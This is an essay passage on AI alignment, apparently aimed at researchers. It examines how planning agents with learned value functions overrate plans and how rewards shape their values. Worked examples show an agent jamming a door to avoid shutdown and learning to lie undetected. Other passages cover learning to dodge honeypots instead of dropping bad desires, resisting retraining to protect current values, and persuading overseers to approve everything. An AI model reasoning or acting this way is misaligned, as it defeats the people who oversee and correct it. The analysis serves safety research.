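A cruder version of the idea, available now, is to search less and start from better proposals. Liu and colleagues' four-legged robot did better this way than with a long search, but it produced fewer new plans.

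### Penalties for unfamiliar plans

A planner can also search widely and subtract a penalty for plans whose results it is unsure of:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{score} - \lambda\, u$$

Here $u$ is the planner's uncertainty about the score, which designers often estimate from the disagreement between several learned models, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the planner is. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes several related methods for agents that learn only from recorded data. Some penalise uncertain predictions, some keep the new policy close to the one that collected the data, and one trains the world model to be pessimistic about unfamiliar actions.

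Byrnes points out in *“Behaviorist” RL Reward Functions Lead to Scheming* (2025) that such a penalty would also stop an AI from coming up with new ideas. Suppose the gem agent can walk eight moves to a gem in an open room, fetch the key, or follow a worthless plan that it badly overrates.

| Plan | Score | Uncertainty | Adjusted, $\lambda=1$ | Adjusted, $\lambda=2$ | Adjusted, $\lambda=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
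| Walk to the open room | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Fetch the key | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Worthless plan | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.60 |

The agent still chooses the worthless plan if the penalty is small, and it stops pursuing the key if the penalty is large. A penalty of 2 gives the right answer here, but the designers couldn't know that in advance. The method also depends on the uncertainty being higher for the worthless plan, which it won't be if all the models have learned the same mistake.

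One commenter on Byrnes's essay considers the problem largely solved, because statisticians have long known how to correct for the optimizer's curse. In the example with normal errors and varying real values, the correction halves each plan's lead over the average. The winner's score is then right on average, but the ranking stays the same. To change the ranking, the planner has to know which scores are less reliable. As a rule of thumb, the commenter suggests subtracting five standard deviations, which in the table would rule out the key.

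The commenter's better point is that the agent can reduce its uncertainty. A cautious agent can run a small, safe experiment before deciding whether to carry out a new plan. The gem agent could try the key on the door of an empty room, see it open, and become confident enough to choose the key plan even with a penalty of 5. This makes caution much less of a drawback for plans that the agent can test in parts. Such experiments don't help with a plan whose first full trial is the dangerous one.

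### Correction by experience

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent in effect tests its values by trying the plans it rates highly. The agent in the earlier example values a worthless glass bead at 1.5 and a gem at 1. If both are equally easy to reach, it takes the bead and gets no reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, the bead's value drops to 0.98 after four trips, and the agent starts choosing the gem.

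Underestimates can last much longer than overestimates. If the agent assigns pearls a value of 0 when they actually bring a reward of 2, it has no reason to collect one and may never discover the error. Experience is best at correcting overrated plans, which are also the ones search selects.

Chen and colleagues tested what happens without this correction. They used DreamerV3, an agent that trains its actor and critic on trajectories simulated by its world model, on 31 tasks, including simulated walking, robot manipulation and simple video games. An "active" agent learned as usual from data it collected by acting. A "passive" agent learned from the active agent's complete recordings. A "tandem" agent received the same batches of data as the active agent, in the same order, and differed only in its initial network weights.

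The two agents that couldn't act during training generally did worse, and their critics kept predicting high returns for trajectories that earned little. Chen and colleagues attribute this to missing feedback. When the active agent's world model wrongly predicts a high reward somewhere, the agent goes there, and the new data corrects the model. The other two agents also learn policies that exploit such mistakes, but they never receive the data that would correct them.

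In a maze task, only the active agent reached the goal. Its final route ran through places that typically appeared 650 times in the training data, compared with 55 for the passive agent's route and 37 for the tandem agent's. At one point the passive agent's world model produced an image of the agent close to the goal when the agent was far away.

In most tasks, passive agents caught up with the active agent when about 10% of their data came from their own actions. Agents that collected new data only when their world model performed unusually badly needed about 6% on average. Training only on recordings of expert behaviour made the problem worse, because experts seldom reach the situations where a learner goes wrong.

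The results for the critics are less clear. Even the active agent's value errors were sometimes larger than the true values, and on one running task the passive agent did fairly well despite overrating its own behaviour. DreamerV3 also acts from its policy rather than planning at each decision. Still, training a policy inside a world model is a form of search against the model and the critic, and without real feedback it led to the overrating expected from the arithmetic above.

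### When correction comes too late

The agent that overrates beads needs four wasted trips to change its mind, but some plans give an agent no second attempt in which to correct a mistake. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the examples of an agent that copies itself to computers outside its developers' control and an agent that edits its own reward function. A low reward afterwards would improve the value function for next time, but it would not undo the harm.

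In both cases, the plan also makes later correction harder. If the developers retrain the original agent, the copy keeps the old values. Once an agent has rewritten its reward function, later rewards follow the new rule and may reinforce that choice. The value function therefore has to evaluate such plans correctly before the agent tries them. Chen and colleagues' remedy doesn't help here, because it relies on the agent making mistakes and surviving them.

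### Too little updating and too much

Later reward can add errors as well as remove them, because it trains the value function to match the reward function, including the reward function's flaws. Designers therefore can't assume that more reward is better. Byrnes describes this dilemma in *Perils of Under- vs Over-sculpting AGI Desires* (2025), where "sculpting" means the gradual shaping of an agent's values by reward.

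Suppose designers produce an agent that assigns lying a value of −10. It still lies now and then while exploring, and each unnoticed lie brings a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of lying becomes positive after 23 unnoticed lies in a row. This is over-sculpting, in which the agent learns to exploit a gap in the reward function. Byrnes's more extreme example is an agent that gets reward from human approval and kidnaps people's families to force them to approve.

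The designers could turn off value updates before the twenty-third lie while letting the world model keep learning. But that would also freeze every mistake in the value function, such as an inflated value for beads. This is under-sculpting, and it leaves goal misgeneralisation in place. The same agent can have values that fit the reward function's flaws in familiar situations and uncorrected values elsewhere.

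In ordinary machine learning, stopping training early often works because a network tends to learn the simple, general pattern before the quirks of the data. Byrnes doubts that this will work for values. He sees no reason why "don't mislead people" would be simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", since both require a model of what other people believe. He expects the agent to learn "don't get caught" first, because catching the agent is what directly makes people visibly annoyed.

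With early stopping, the agent's final values depend on the order in which it happened to learn things, which Byrnes considers a minor danger. He worries more that the concepts behind those values keep changing. Suppose designers give an agent a fixed, strong liking for "human flourishing". As its world model improves, it will consider plans that fit some of its associations with that phrase and clash with others. A person could then consult their own feelings about the plan, but Byrnes thinks the agent would have no such feelings. A commenter doubts this, noting that language models already reason in detail about unusual moral cases with intuitions they learned from text and training.

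Byrnes looks for a solution in restricting updates to certain situations, and he thinks human compassion may work like this. He hypothesises that the brain learns to recognise other people's distress only when they are physically present, but applies what it has learned even when they are far away. A person who profits from secretly harming an absent friend would therefore not learn to stop caring. The same commenter objects that for most of history people felt little compassion for slaves who suffered in front of them, and credits culture with much of what we now call compassion. If the commenter is right, evolution may not have solved the problem as neatly as Byrnes suggests.

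### Punishment and the prisoner

Designers might hope to remove an unwanted desire by giving the agent fake opportunities to misbehave, known as honeypots, and penalising it when it takes them. Byrnes argues against this with the analogy of a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been caught and harshly punished each time. Then a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, and a bus is about to leave for a country that won't send him back. If punishment had removed his desire to escape, he would stay in his cell and wait for the police. Byrnes considers this absurd and expects him to get on the bus.

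In his account, the agent has one concept for breaking rules and getting away with it, which it likes, and another for breaking rules and getting caught, which it dislikes. When it falls for a honeypot, it learns that this opportunity fell under the second concept. It gets better at telling the two apart but still likes the first. Likewise, someone who buys a bad scone learns to avoid that shop's scones but still likes good ones.

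*The Case for Satiating Cheaply Satisfied AI Preferences* describes a similar process in a hypothetical AI takeover. Each time developers catch the AI misbehaving and train against what it did, they select for a version that is more patient or harder to catch, until they no longer see misbehaviour.

The prison analogy assumes a lasting motive. The prisoner wanted to be free long before he tried to escape, and everything he enjoys outside keeps that wish alive. An AI's liking for breaking rules might have come only from a few small rewards, in which case penalties could outweigh it. The outcome also depends on how the agent's world model represents the theft of the guard's key. If it has a single concept for taking the key, a penalty lowers the value of every such theft. Only an agent that distinguishes thefts that are seen from those that aren't can learn to avoid getting caught instead of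 learning not to steal. Capable agents will probably make that distinction, but no experiment cited here measures which lesson a planning agent learns.

Rohin Shah, whose team repeated the CoinRun experiment, raised three objections in the comments on Byrnes's essay:

- Training rewards an agent for results within some limited time. Secretly gaining power should appeal to the agent only if it pays off within that time, which is currently short.
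- AI assistants that watch for misbehaviour don't have to be perfect. They only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. Shah complains that Byrnes treats the hostile AI as flawless and the helpful ones as full of holes.
- The first overseer can be a human who isn't scheming. Each trustworthy AI can then help to oversee the training of the next, so the process doesn't have to start with an untrustworthy assistant.

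Byrnes accepted the third point as a valid answer to his essay, which he revised, though he doubts the approach for other reasons. He replied to the second point that his claim is only about what the AI would want if it were sure of getting away with it, whether or not it ever gets the chance. He compares the AI to a child who enjoys climbing trees and would love to go to outer space. It is easy to keep the child from going, but he would still want to go unless he had been kept off every tree and hill.

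On the first point, Byrnes answered that people make plans far longer than any period over which they have been rewarded, giving the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a career plan for the next thirty years. The strength of Shah's objection depends on the agent's design. It is strong for the value functions described so far, which discount the future. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 0.003% of its full amount. The objection is weaker for the agents Byrnes has in mind, which attach values to concepts and can find a distant result attractive as soon as they think of it.

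### Agents that protect their values

So far the designers have controlled how much the agent's values change, but an agent with enough foresight could control this too. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. He calls this deliberate incomplete exploration, where an agent avoids an experience because it predicts that the experience would change what it wants.

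Suppose the gem agent values gems at 1 and pearls at 0, although its reward function gives 2 for a pearl. It predicts that a single visit to the pearl room would turn it into a pearl collector. It expects to collect 100 gems if it stays away and 100 pearls if it goes, which its present values score at 100 and 0 respectively. It therefore stays away and never receives the reward that would have corrected its values.

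None of the planners described so far could reason like this. To do so, an agent needs a world model that predicts how training will change the agent itself, and it has to plan far enough ahead for that change to matter. An agent with those abilities might also have more direct options, such as lowering its own learning rate.

Byrnes thinks the tendency is a strong default for agents that care about the distant future, but not a certainty. An agent's other desires can make it welcome some changes, and people are often glad that their wishes have changed with age. The tendency would be dangerous if it stopped a sound reward function from correcting bad values, but it could also protect good values from a flawed one.

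The best way for an agent to protect its values also depends on how training works. If each reward changes the value of whatever the agent has just experienced, the agent should avoid experiences that would change its values. If training instead favours whole policies that earn high rewards, the agent can protect its values by earning those rewards, because training is then unlikely to change it much. In that case, good behaviour during training is weak evidence of what the agent values.

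*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports some of this reasoning in a language model. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, and Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. The finding is only indirect evidence about the agents discussed here, because GLM-5.3 reasons in text rather than by scoring simulated outcomes with a separate value function.

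## From learned values to power-seeking: the instrumental convergence argument

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 expected almost any capable agent to protect its current values. According to their instrumental convergence thesis, some means help with so many different ends that agents with very different goals will pursue them. Besides keeping its goals unchanged, an agent usually gains from staying in operation, acquiring resources, learning more and keeping its options open. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats most of these means as forms of power, which he understands as the ability to influence what happens.

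Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that agents won't necessarily pursue power just because it would help with many goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe requires the even stronger claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

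### The argument for a planning agent

For an agent that plans with a learned value function, the argument has five premises:

1. The agent's values concern future states of the world.
2. Its plans, or the values it assigns to their final states, reach far enough ahead for power to pay off.
3. Its world model predicts that resources or continued operation will help.
4. Its planner finds plans that secure them.
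5. Nothing else in its values outweighs the gain.

If all five hold, the agent chooses a plan that secures power, because that plan gets the highest score. This is true even if power has never brought it a reward, just as the key never had. An agent may also come to like power for its own sake, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

Suppose the gem agent can collect a gem worth 1 on every move. After ten moves, the staff will come through a door and switch it off. The agent is beside the door now and won't pass it again. Jamming the door takes three moves, and then nobody can ever switch the agent off. Its world model has learned that jammed doors keep people out and that an agent that is off collects nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, collecting gems until the staff arrive scores 6.5. Jamming the door first scores

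$$\frac{0.9^3}{1-0.9} = 7.3$$

so the agent jams the door, although it has never been better off for jamming one. If its values subtract 1 from any plan that involves jamming a door, the score falls to 6.3 and the agent leaves the door alone.

### What the theorems count

Several theorems make the phrase "most goals" precise. In a simple example, an agent at a fork can go left to a switch that turns it off for good, or right to a room where it can end up with either a gem or a pearl. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, one value to each.

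| Off | Gem | Pearl | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Switch off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Switch off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Go right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Go right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Go right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Go right |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases because two of the three outcomes require it. If 99 of 100 outcomes required staying on, it would be best in 99% of cases.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved general results of this kind. They define the power of a state $s$ as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions $R$:

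$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the best possible return from $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for already being in $s$, and the fraction converts the return into an average per step. If every state's reward is an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2. A doorway from which the agent can step to the gem or the pearl, and stay there, has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

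Their broadest theorem covers agents that maximise average reward over an endless run. Given two sets of lasting outcomes, such an agent tends to end up in the larger one, provided it contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one. Being off is a single lasting outcome, so when there are several others, avoiding it is optimal under most reward functions. A related theorem applies at any discount factor, but only if the two sets of options match step by step, and they do in few environments.

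These results assume a finite, fully observable environment and an optimal policy. They concern keeping options open, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents will also accumulate resources at others' expense. They also describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the agent doesn't have to be optimal. Its decision procedure only has to be retargetable, which means that whenever an assignment of values leads it to shut down, swapping some of those values leads it to stay on. If $n$ different swaps work in every such case, and they never produce the same assignment twice, then at least $n$ times as many assignments lead to staying on as to shutting down, and at the fork $n$ is 2.

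An agent is retargetable only if it can reach the alternatives. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an early program called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so changing the value of the game's items could not send it elsewhere. A program that can explore three more rooms stays in the first room only if it values a key more than a sword, and swapping those values makes it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect powerful planners to be retargetable too, as long as they reliably find high-scoring outcomes.

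If four of the player's five actions in the same game were fatal, an agent that picked actions at random would die 80% of the time. An agent that chose actions by scoring final outcomes would usually take the one safe action, because that action can lead to far more outcomes than the fatal ones.

Tarsney's results don't require rewards. He considers an agent that faces a finite decision tree and maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. The agent's goals are unknown, so he draws them from a distribution that favours no outcome over another and excludes only complete indifference. In his account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the outcomes.

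One proof shows that if a position offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it over the other. Staying in operation roughly fits this description, since an agent that is still running can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed. If a position widens the agent's range of possible outcomes in every direction, as an all-purpose resource like money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. It will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach that position.

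Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what such agents will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes, and an agent values each outcome it likes at 1 and the rest at 0. The first position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that likes three of the outcomes prefers the first position, which gives it an expected value of 1 instead of 0.83. An agent that likes only one prefers the second, which gives it 0.5 instead of 0.33.

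Tarsney concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis may predict little in a world of many competing agents, where most ways of gaining power involve trade-offs. It predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost any goal.

### From possible goals to trained agents

The main objection is that these theorems count possible goals, but training doesn't pick a goal at random. Thorstad imagines that he could help an old lady across the street, or rob, blackmail or murder her. He values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four outcomes, 18 make a crime the best option. We can't infer from this how easily he could have become a criminal, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random.

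He also shows that the count depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Suppose designers replace the off switch at the fork with a door to "Dreamland", a closed network of 98 states in which the agent can only count sheep. Then 98% of the possible assignments favour Dreamland. If agents behaved this way, designers could remove the danger by giving every agent a Dreamland. If agents would treat all sheep-counting as much the same, the number of outcomes doesn't determine their choice, and counting outcomes gives little reason to expect them to avoid the off switch either. A learned value function would probably treat the sheep-counting states alike, because their latent states would be similar.

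Thorstad draws on the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that very capable agents may tend to keep their options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving it fewer others to interact with. He thinks nobody can show that agents will seek power in a troubling sense without assuming more about what they want.

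*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) adds an assumption about training by counting only the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In CoinRun, these include both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. The agent then enters a new situation where one action shuts it down. If it can reach $n$ states that it could revisit forever, avoiding shutdown is the better choice for at least $n$ out of every $n+1$ of these goals, or at least 90% when there are nine such states.

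The proof takes a goal that favours shutdown and swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those states. The agent can collect the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other repeatedly, so after the swap it does better by staying on. This works only if the discounted number of visits to the state is greater than 1. A state where the agent can remain must be at most 22 moves away if the discount factor is 0.9, or at most 459 if it is 0.99.

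The reply answers only part of the objection. Krakovna and Kramar assume the agent can't get back to any state it visited in training, so training puts no limit on the rewards that matter in the new situation. They also assume training picks at random among the goals compatible with training. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which summarises this research, says their proof replaces one idealisation with another.

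A learned value function gives related states related values, so the values it can assign in a new situation are constrained. Brown and Young successfully predicted agents' preferences from their training, which is further evidence that these values aren't drawn at random, but predictable values can still favour power.

Thorstad expects a superintelligent agent trained on reasonably good data to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. In a planning agent, that conclusion affects the choice of plan only if the value function reflects it. A world model can predict exactly what people would condemn while the value function gives that condemnation no weight, so a better understanding of morality doesn't guarantee better choices.

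Training could strengthen or weaken a tendency to seek power. Ngo and colleagues argue that an agent with a power-seeking goal would behave well as long as it expected penalties for misbehaving, and that the resulting rewards would reinforce the goal. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith considers the more hopeful possibility that it may not be very hard to train systems not to seek power in unintended ways if developers actually try, as no one did when humans evolved.

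In *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes gives a reason to expect convergence that doesn't rely on shuffling rewards. He points out that most things an agent could learn to value, such as whatever a random word in the dictionary refers to, are lasting patterns that the agent could in principle expand or make more certain without limit. An agent that likes bridges could keep building them, and an agent that wants only one bridge could keep making it safer.

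Power would help the first of these two agents far more than the second. Suppose the first agent values each bridge at 1 and expects to build 10 before people switch it off, or 10,000 if it stops them. Stopping them is then worth 9,990 to it. If the second agent values its bridge at 1 and is already 99% sure of keeping it, more power is worth at most 0.01 to it, and even a slight dislike of taking power would outweigh that. Byrnes's argument therefore makes it plausible that power would help with most learned goals, but not that it would help enough to make an agent seek it.

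### Preferences about more than the future

The dictionary also contains words like "politely", which describe how someone acts rather than the result. Byrnes discusses preferences of this kind in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, using an example from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A restaurant customer pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back, and so on. This wastes money if the customer cares only about which pizza they end up with, but not if they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth.

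A preference about future states depends only on how things stand after a plan is finished, typically long after. Other preferences can depend on what happens while the plan is carried out. In 2018 Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour is optimal for some preference about whole histories, so planning well doesn't by itself make an agent seek power.

However, caring about whole histories does not by itself prevent power-seeking. A commenter on Byrnes's essay cites Alex Turner's finding that such preferences lead to even more power-seeking than preferences about states. The agent would need a particular preference that counts against taking power. Tarsney observes that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake as to be averse to it.

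A planner like MuZero can act on preferences about what happens during a plan, because it includes the reward it predicts at every step when it scores the plan. If it predicted a penalty for each step on which people had lost control, a plan to take control and give it back later would be penalised for every step in between. But the agent can learn to predict that penalty only if its reward function can detect a loss of control.

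People seem to have many such preferences. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of pride. He thinks people constantly imagine how they look to their friends and idols, and that the imagined approval is immediately rewarding. For example, someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little pride while wearing them. Similarly, someone who is proud of being honest has a reason to reject a plan that begins with a lie, even if the plan would end well.

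### Paperclips with people in control

Byrnes uses this idea to sketch an AI that makes as many paperclips as it can but is also corrigible, meaning that it lets people switch it off or change its goals. The AI scores each plan on how well it fits two concepts, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and "the humans will remain in control". It combines the scores and picks a plan that does well on both. The word "remain" matters because an AI could satisfy "the humans will ultimately wind up in control" by disempowering people now and restoring their power much later.

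Here is how such an AI might score three plans, with invented numbers:

| Plan | Paperclips | Control | Equal weights | Control weighted 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a factory that the staff approve | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Seize the city's steel and electricity | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Talk the staff into approving everything | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The AI prefers the approved factory to the seizure with equal weights, but prefers the seizure when control gets only 20% of the weight. A minimum control score of 0.8 would rule out the seizure at any weighting, but it would still allow the third plan, which scores highest in both columns. If the staff now approve whatever the AI suggests, the third plan's correct control score might be 0.2. Its equal-weight score would then be 0.58, and the factory would score highest.

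A long search is likely to find a plan that the control score overrates, just as the Go adversaries found positions that KataGo overrated. A critic in the comments on Byrnes's essay argues that some plans nobody wants will get a high combined score, and that an optimiser strong enough to do something important will probably find them. Byrnes had addressed the related worry that the AI might modify itself so that it no longer cared about human control. He argues that it would presumably have to plan that change, and that such a plan would score very badly on control. This protects against losses of control that the AI recognises, but not against ones it misjudges. Byrnes also admits that the AI could change itself by accident.

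Another commenter argues that control depends on what would happen if people tried to use the switch. If the predicted course of a plan includes no such attempt, a score based only on predicted events could be perfect even though the AI has disabled the switch. A planner could guard against this by having its world model simulate an attempt to press the switch during each plan. That would reveal a disabled switch, but it would not reveal that the AI had persuaded people never to press it.

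The concept can also fail when the world changes, even if the AI isn't looking for loopholes. Suppose the AI learned what "control" means from companies where managers read every proposal before signing it. Later, the managers have an assistant program read the proposals, and they sign whatever it recommends. They no longer understand what they are signing, so the old concept doesn't clearly settle whether they are in control. Byrnes suggests that the AI could notice when the associations that make up a concept no longer hold, and then lower the plan's score or ask a person. He calls this a hard and open problem.

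The two preferences may not stay in balance, either. Byrnes likes candy but also wants to stay healthy, so when he isn't hungry he might throw out all his candy and make it harder to buy more. Similarly, an AI with two competing preferences could act on one at a favourable moment and permanently weaken the other. Designers might not be able to predict which one it would weaken.

The critic wants Byrnes to define his second concept mathematically, and notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group, worked on corrigibility for years without finding a satisfactory definition. Byrnes replies that nobody knows how to formalise such concepts, but that people plan with them all the time. For example, "going to the football game" combines actions, expectations and results. He offers the proposal as a rebuttal to the claim that this line of research is doomed, not as a finished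 plan, and has since become somewhat more sceptical of it.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) formally define a version of corrigibility called shutdown instructability. They prove that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. Designers would still need a way to train a value function that matches the definition.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Max Harms proposes dropping the paperclip goal and making corrigibility the AI's only goal, because other goals give it reasons to resist being shut down. This would leave only the control column in the table, where the approved factory scores 0.95 and the persuasion plan 0.85. A longer search could still find a plan whose control score was wrongly close to 1, but the AI would no longer have a reason to weaken control in order to make more paperclips.

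*“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”* is more pessimistic. It argues that training produces only brittle stand-ins for corrigibility, which look right in training but could fail badly in a more capable AI. It also argues that training for corrigibility conflicts with training for intelligence, because solving hard problems requires finding clever new strategies.

An AI's concept of control might not have to match ours exactly. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that image classifiers can be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no person would make. But a classifier usually doesn't choose which images it receives, whereas a planner searches for the plans it scores highest. The essay also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange, alien drives to stop AIs smarter than humans from seeking power.

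### Short horizons and discounting

The more an agent discounts the future, the less it gains from power. The gem agent beside the door shows how strong this effect can be. The last column of this table lists how much the agent's values would have to lower its rating of the jamming plan for it to leave the door alone.

| Discount factor | Collect gems until switched off | Jam the door first | Penalty needed |
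|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 2.6 | None |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 97.0 | 87.5 |
| 0.999 | 10.0 | 997.0 | 987.0 |

An aversion that is strong enough at a discount factor of 0.9 has almost no effect at 0.99. A safety test of a short-sighted agent could therefore be misleading about a more far-sighted agent with the same aversion.

Discounting gives less protection if the agent can wait. If it could jam the door at any time, it would do better to collect gems until three moves before the staff arrived. At that point jamming is the better choice at any discount factor above about 0.79, compared with 0.89 when the agent has to act ten moves ahead.

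The planner's horizon also affects whether the gem agent jams the door. Suppose the agent has a discount factor of 0.9 but simulates only eight moves, so its predictions stop before the staff arrive. If its value function has never learned about the switch, the agent expects endless gems whether or not the door is jammed. The usual plan then scores 10 and jamming scores 7.3, so the agent leaves the door alone. With a ten-move horizon, the agent would jam the door if its value function correctly assigned a value of 0 to being switched off. With the eight-move horizon, it would jam the door only if its value function had learned that a working switch means fewer gems.

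Short horizons also limit what an agent can do. Byrnes sees very good reasons to expect powerful future AIs to have preferences about the distant future. Agents that attach values to concepts don't depend on a fixed horizon.

### Which premises come with the design

The planning architecture lets the agent work out how to reach its goals. The same search that finds the key can also find that jamming the door prevents shutdown, without any training on how to do this. Designers partly control how far ahead the agent looks, since they set the discount factor and the horizon. But a value function that has learned the benefits of power can count them in a plan's value even when they fall beyond the horizon.

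An agent can plan to avoid being switched off only if its world model has learned that it has an off switch, that people can use it, and what would happen if they did. A MuZero agent trained only on Go has learned none of this, so it can't plan to stay on, however highly it values winning. This obstacle will shrink as world models cover more of the world, even if the agents' values stay the same.

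The agent's values also depend on training. The scoring rule works just as well with values that level off, penalties for what happens along the way, and a strong dislike of taking control. None of the theorems models how training shapes an agent's values, so we can't use them to predict which of these it will learn. The argument is strongest for an agent that has a broad world model and a long planning horizon, always wants more of something, and has learned no strong reason to leave the off switch alone.

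## When the reasoning itself does the evaluating

The agents described so far use a separate value function to judge plans. In the discussion under Steven Byrnes's short posts, a commenter objects that in a very capable agent, the value function may do little of the judging. A simple value function learns from plans the agent has already tried, so it may misjudge an abstract plan unlike any of them. The world model generalises further and can include beliefs about the agent and what it wants. The agent's reasoning could then produce an evaluation along with the plan, such as "this has a 70% chance of achieving my goals", and the value function would only have to pass that number on.

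The commenter sketches how this could happen without anyone designing it. An agent that is stuck on a problem asks itself what its goals are, and the answer leads to a better plan, so asking gains value. Later it checks whether a plan would really meet those goals and finds mistakes the value function had not caught, so checking gains value too. Whenever this explicit check gives a better estimate than the value function, training moves the value function closer to that estimate. Eventually, the agent pursues a goal that is stored as a belief in its world model.

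Designers would not find such an agent's bad values by searching its value function, because the goal is in its world model. Reward might not correct the goal either, because a world model learns from errors in its predictions rather than from reward.

### The locked cabinet

Byrnes replies with the example of picking the lock on a cabinet to eat the candy inside. The world model predicts whether the plan will work, and nobody can make themselves expect success by wanting it. The value function needs only a positive weight on "me eating candy", which it has because candy has led to reward before. He describes it as roughly linear:

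$$V(\text{thought}) \approx \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is how active concept $i$ is in the thought, and $w_i$ is the weight learned for it from past rewards. Suppose eating candy has a weight of 5, and standing up while tired has a weight of −2. If the lock looks easy, the candy concept is active at, say, 0.9, and the plan scores $4.5 - 2 = 2.5$. If the lock would take six hours to open, the concept is active at only 0.2, and the plan scores −1. The scores differ even though the value function contains no information about locks.

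The commenter accepted this correction and moved to harder cases. One is a long chain of subgoals, which needs saved estimates like those in the microscope example. Another is comparing outcomes of very different sizes, since saving 1,000 lives doesn't feel 1,000 times as good as saving one. Suppose one plan saves one life for certain and another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten lives on average. But if the value function assigns 1 to saving one life and 4 to saving 1,000, the first plan scores 1 and the second scores 0.04. Someone who picks the second plan seems to be following the calculation rather than the feeling.

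Byrnes answers that this person must still care about the result of the calculation. The world model predicts which plan saves more lives, and the value function makes saving lives attractive. If the person defined "utility" as the share of the world's shirts with an odd number of buttons, they would feel no urge to increase it.

He also doubts that people do much long-range work for the sake of its distant results. Someone saving for a car can feel proud from the first day, so the saving is rewarding right away. The commenter agreed that this is probably how people stay motivated, but argued that the immediate reward doesn't determine which plan they choose. On this view, wanting to be a careful thinker leads someone to start thinking about what to do, and they then choose a plan through that reasoning.

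In terms of the equation, the two views are more similar than they sound. The commenter's agent has a large weight on one concept, "expected success at my goals", and small weights on everything else. Byrnes accepts that an agent could have such a concept and value it. They disagree about what keeps the content of that concept tied to reward. Byrnes thinks constant correction does. He imagines a jazz lover who becomes depressed, puts on some jazz, gets no pleasure from it, and learns not to bother when she is in that mood. Similarly, an agent would lose interest in explicit goals that had drifted away from anything rewarding.

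This correction works when results come quickly. If each disappointment removes a tenth of the weight on the explicit estimate, seven disappointments cut the weight by more than half. But a plan that takes thirty years may produce no clear disappointment until it is finished, and approval along the way can keep the weight high. Byrnes's reply is therefore convincing for the candy example but weaker for the long-range plans the commenter has in mind.

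### Aims inside the plan generator

The commenter also raises the more alarming possibility that the part of the agent that generates plans could come to contain an optimiser with its own aims. If the optimiser were clever enough, it could propose plans that score well but serve those aims. A good reward function, and a value function that matched it, would then not be enough.

Byrnes thinks a second planner is unlikely to develop inside the world model. Programmers will give the world model a learning method that searches among plausible models of the world, not among all possible programs. A second planner would also be a very inefficient copy of machinery the agent already has. He worries much more about the ordinary case, in which every part works as designed and the agent carries out a terrible plan.

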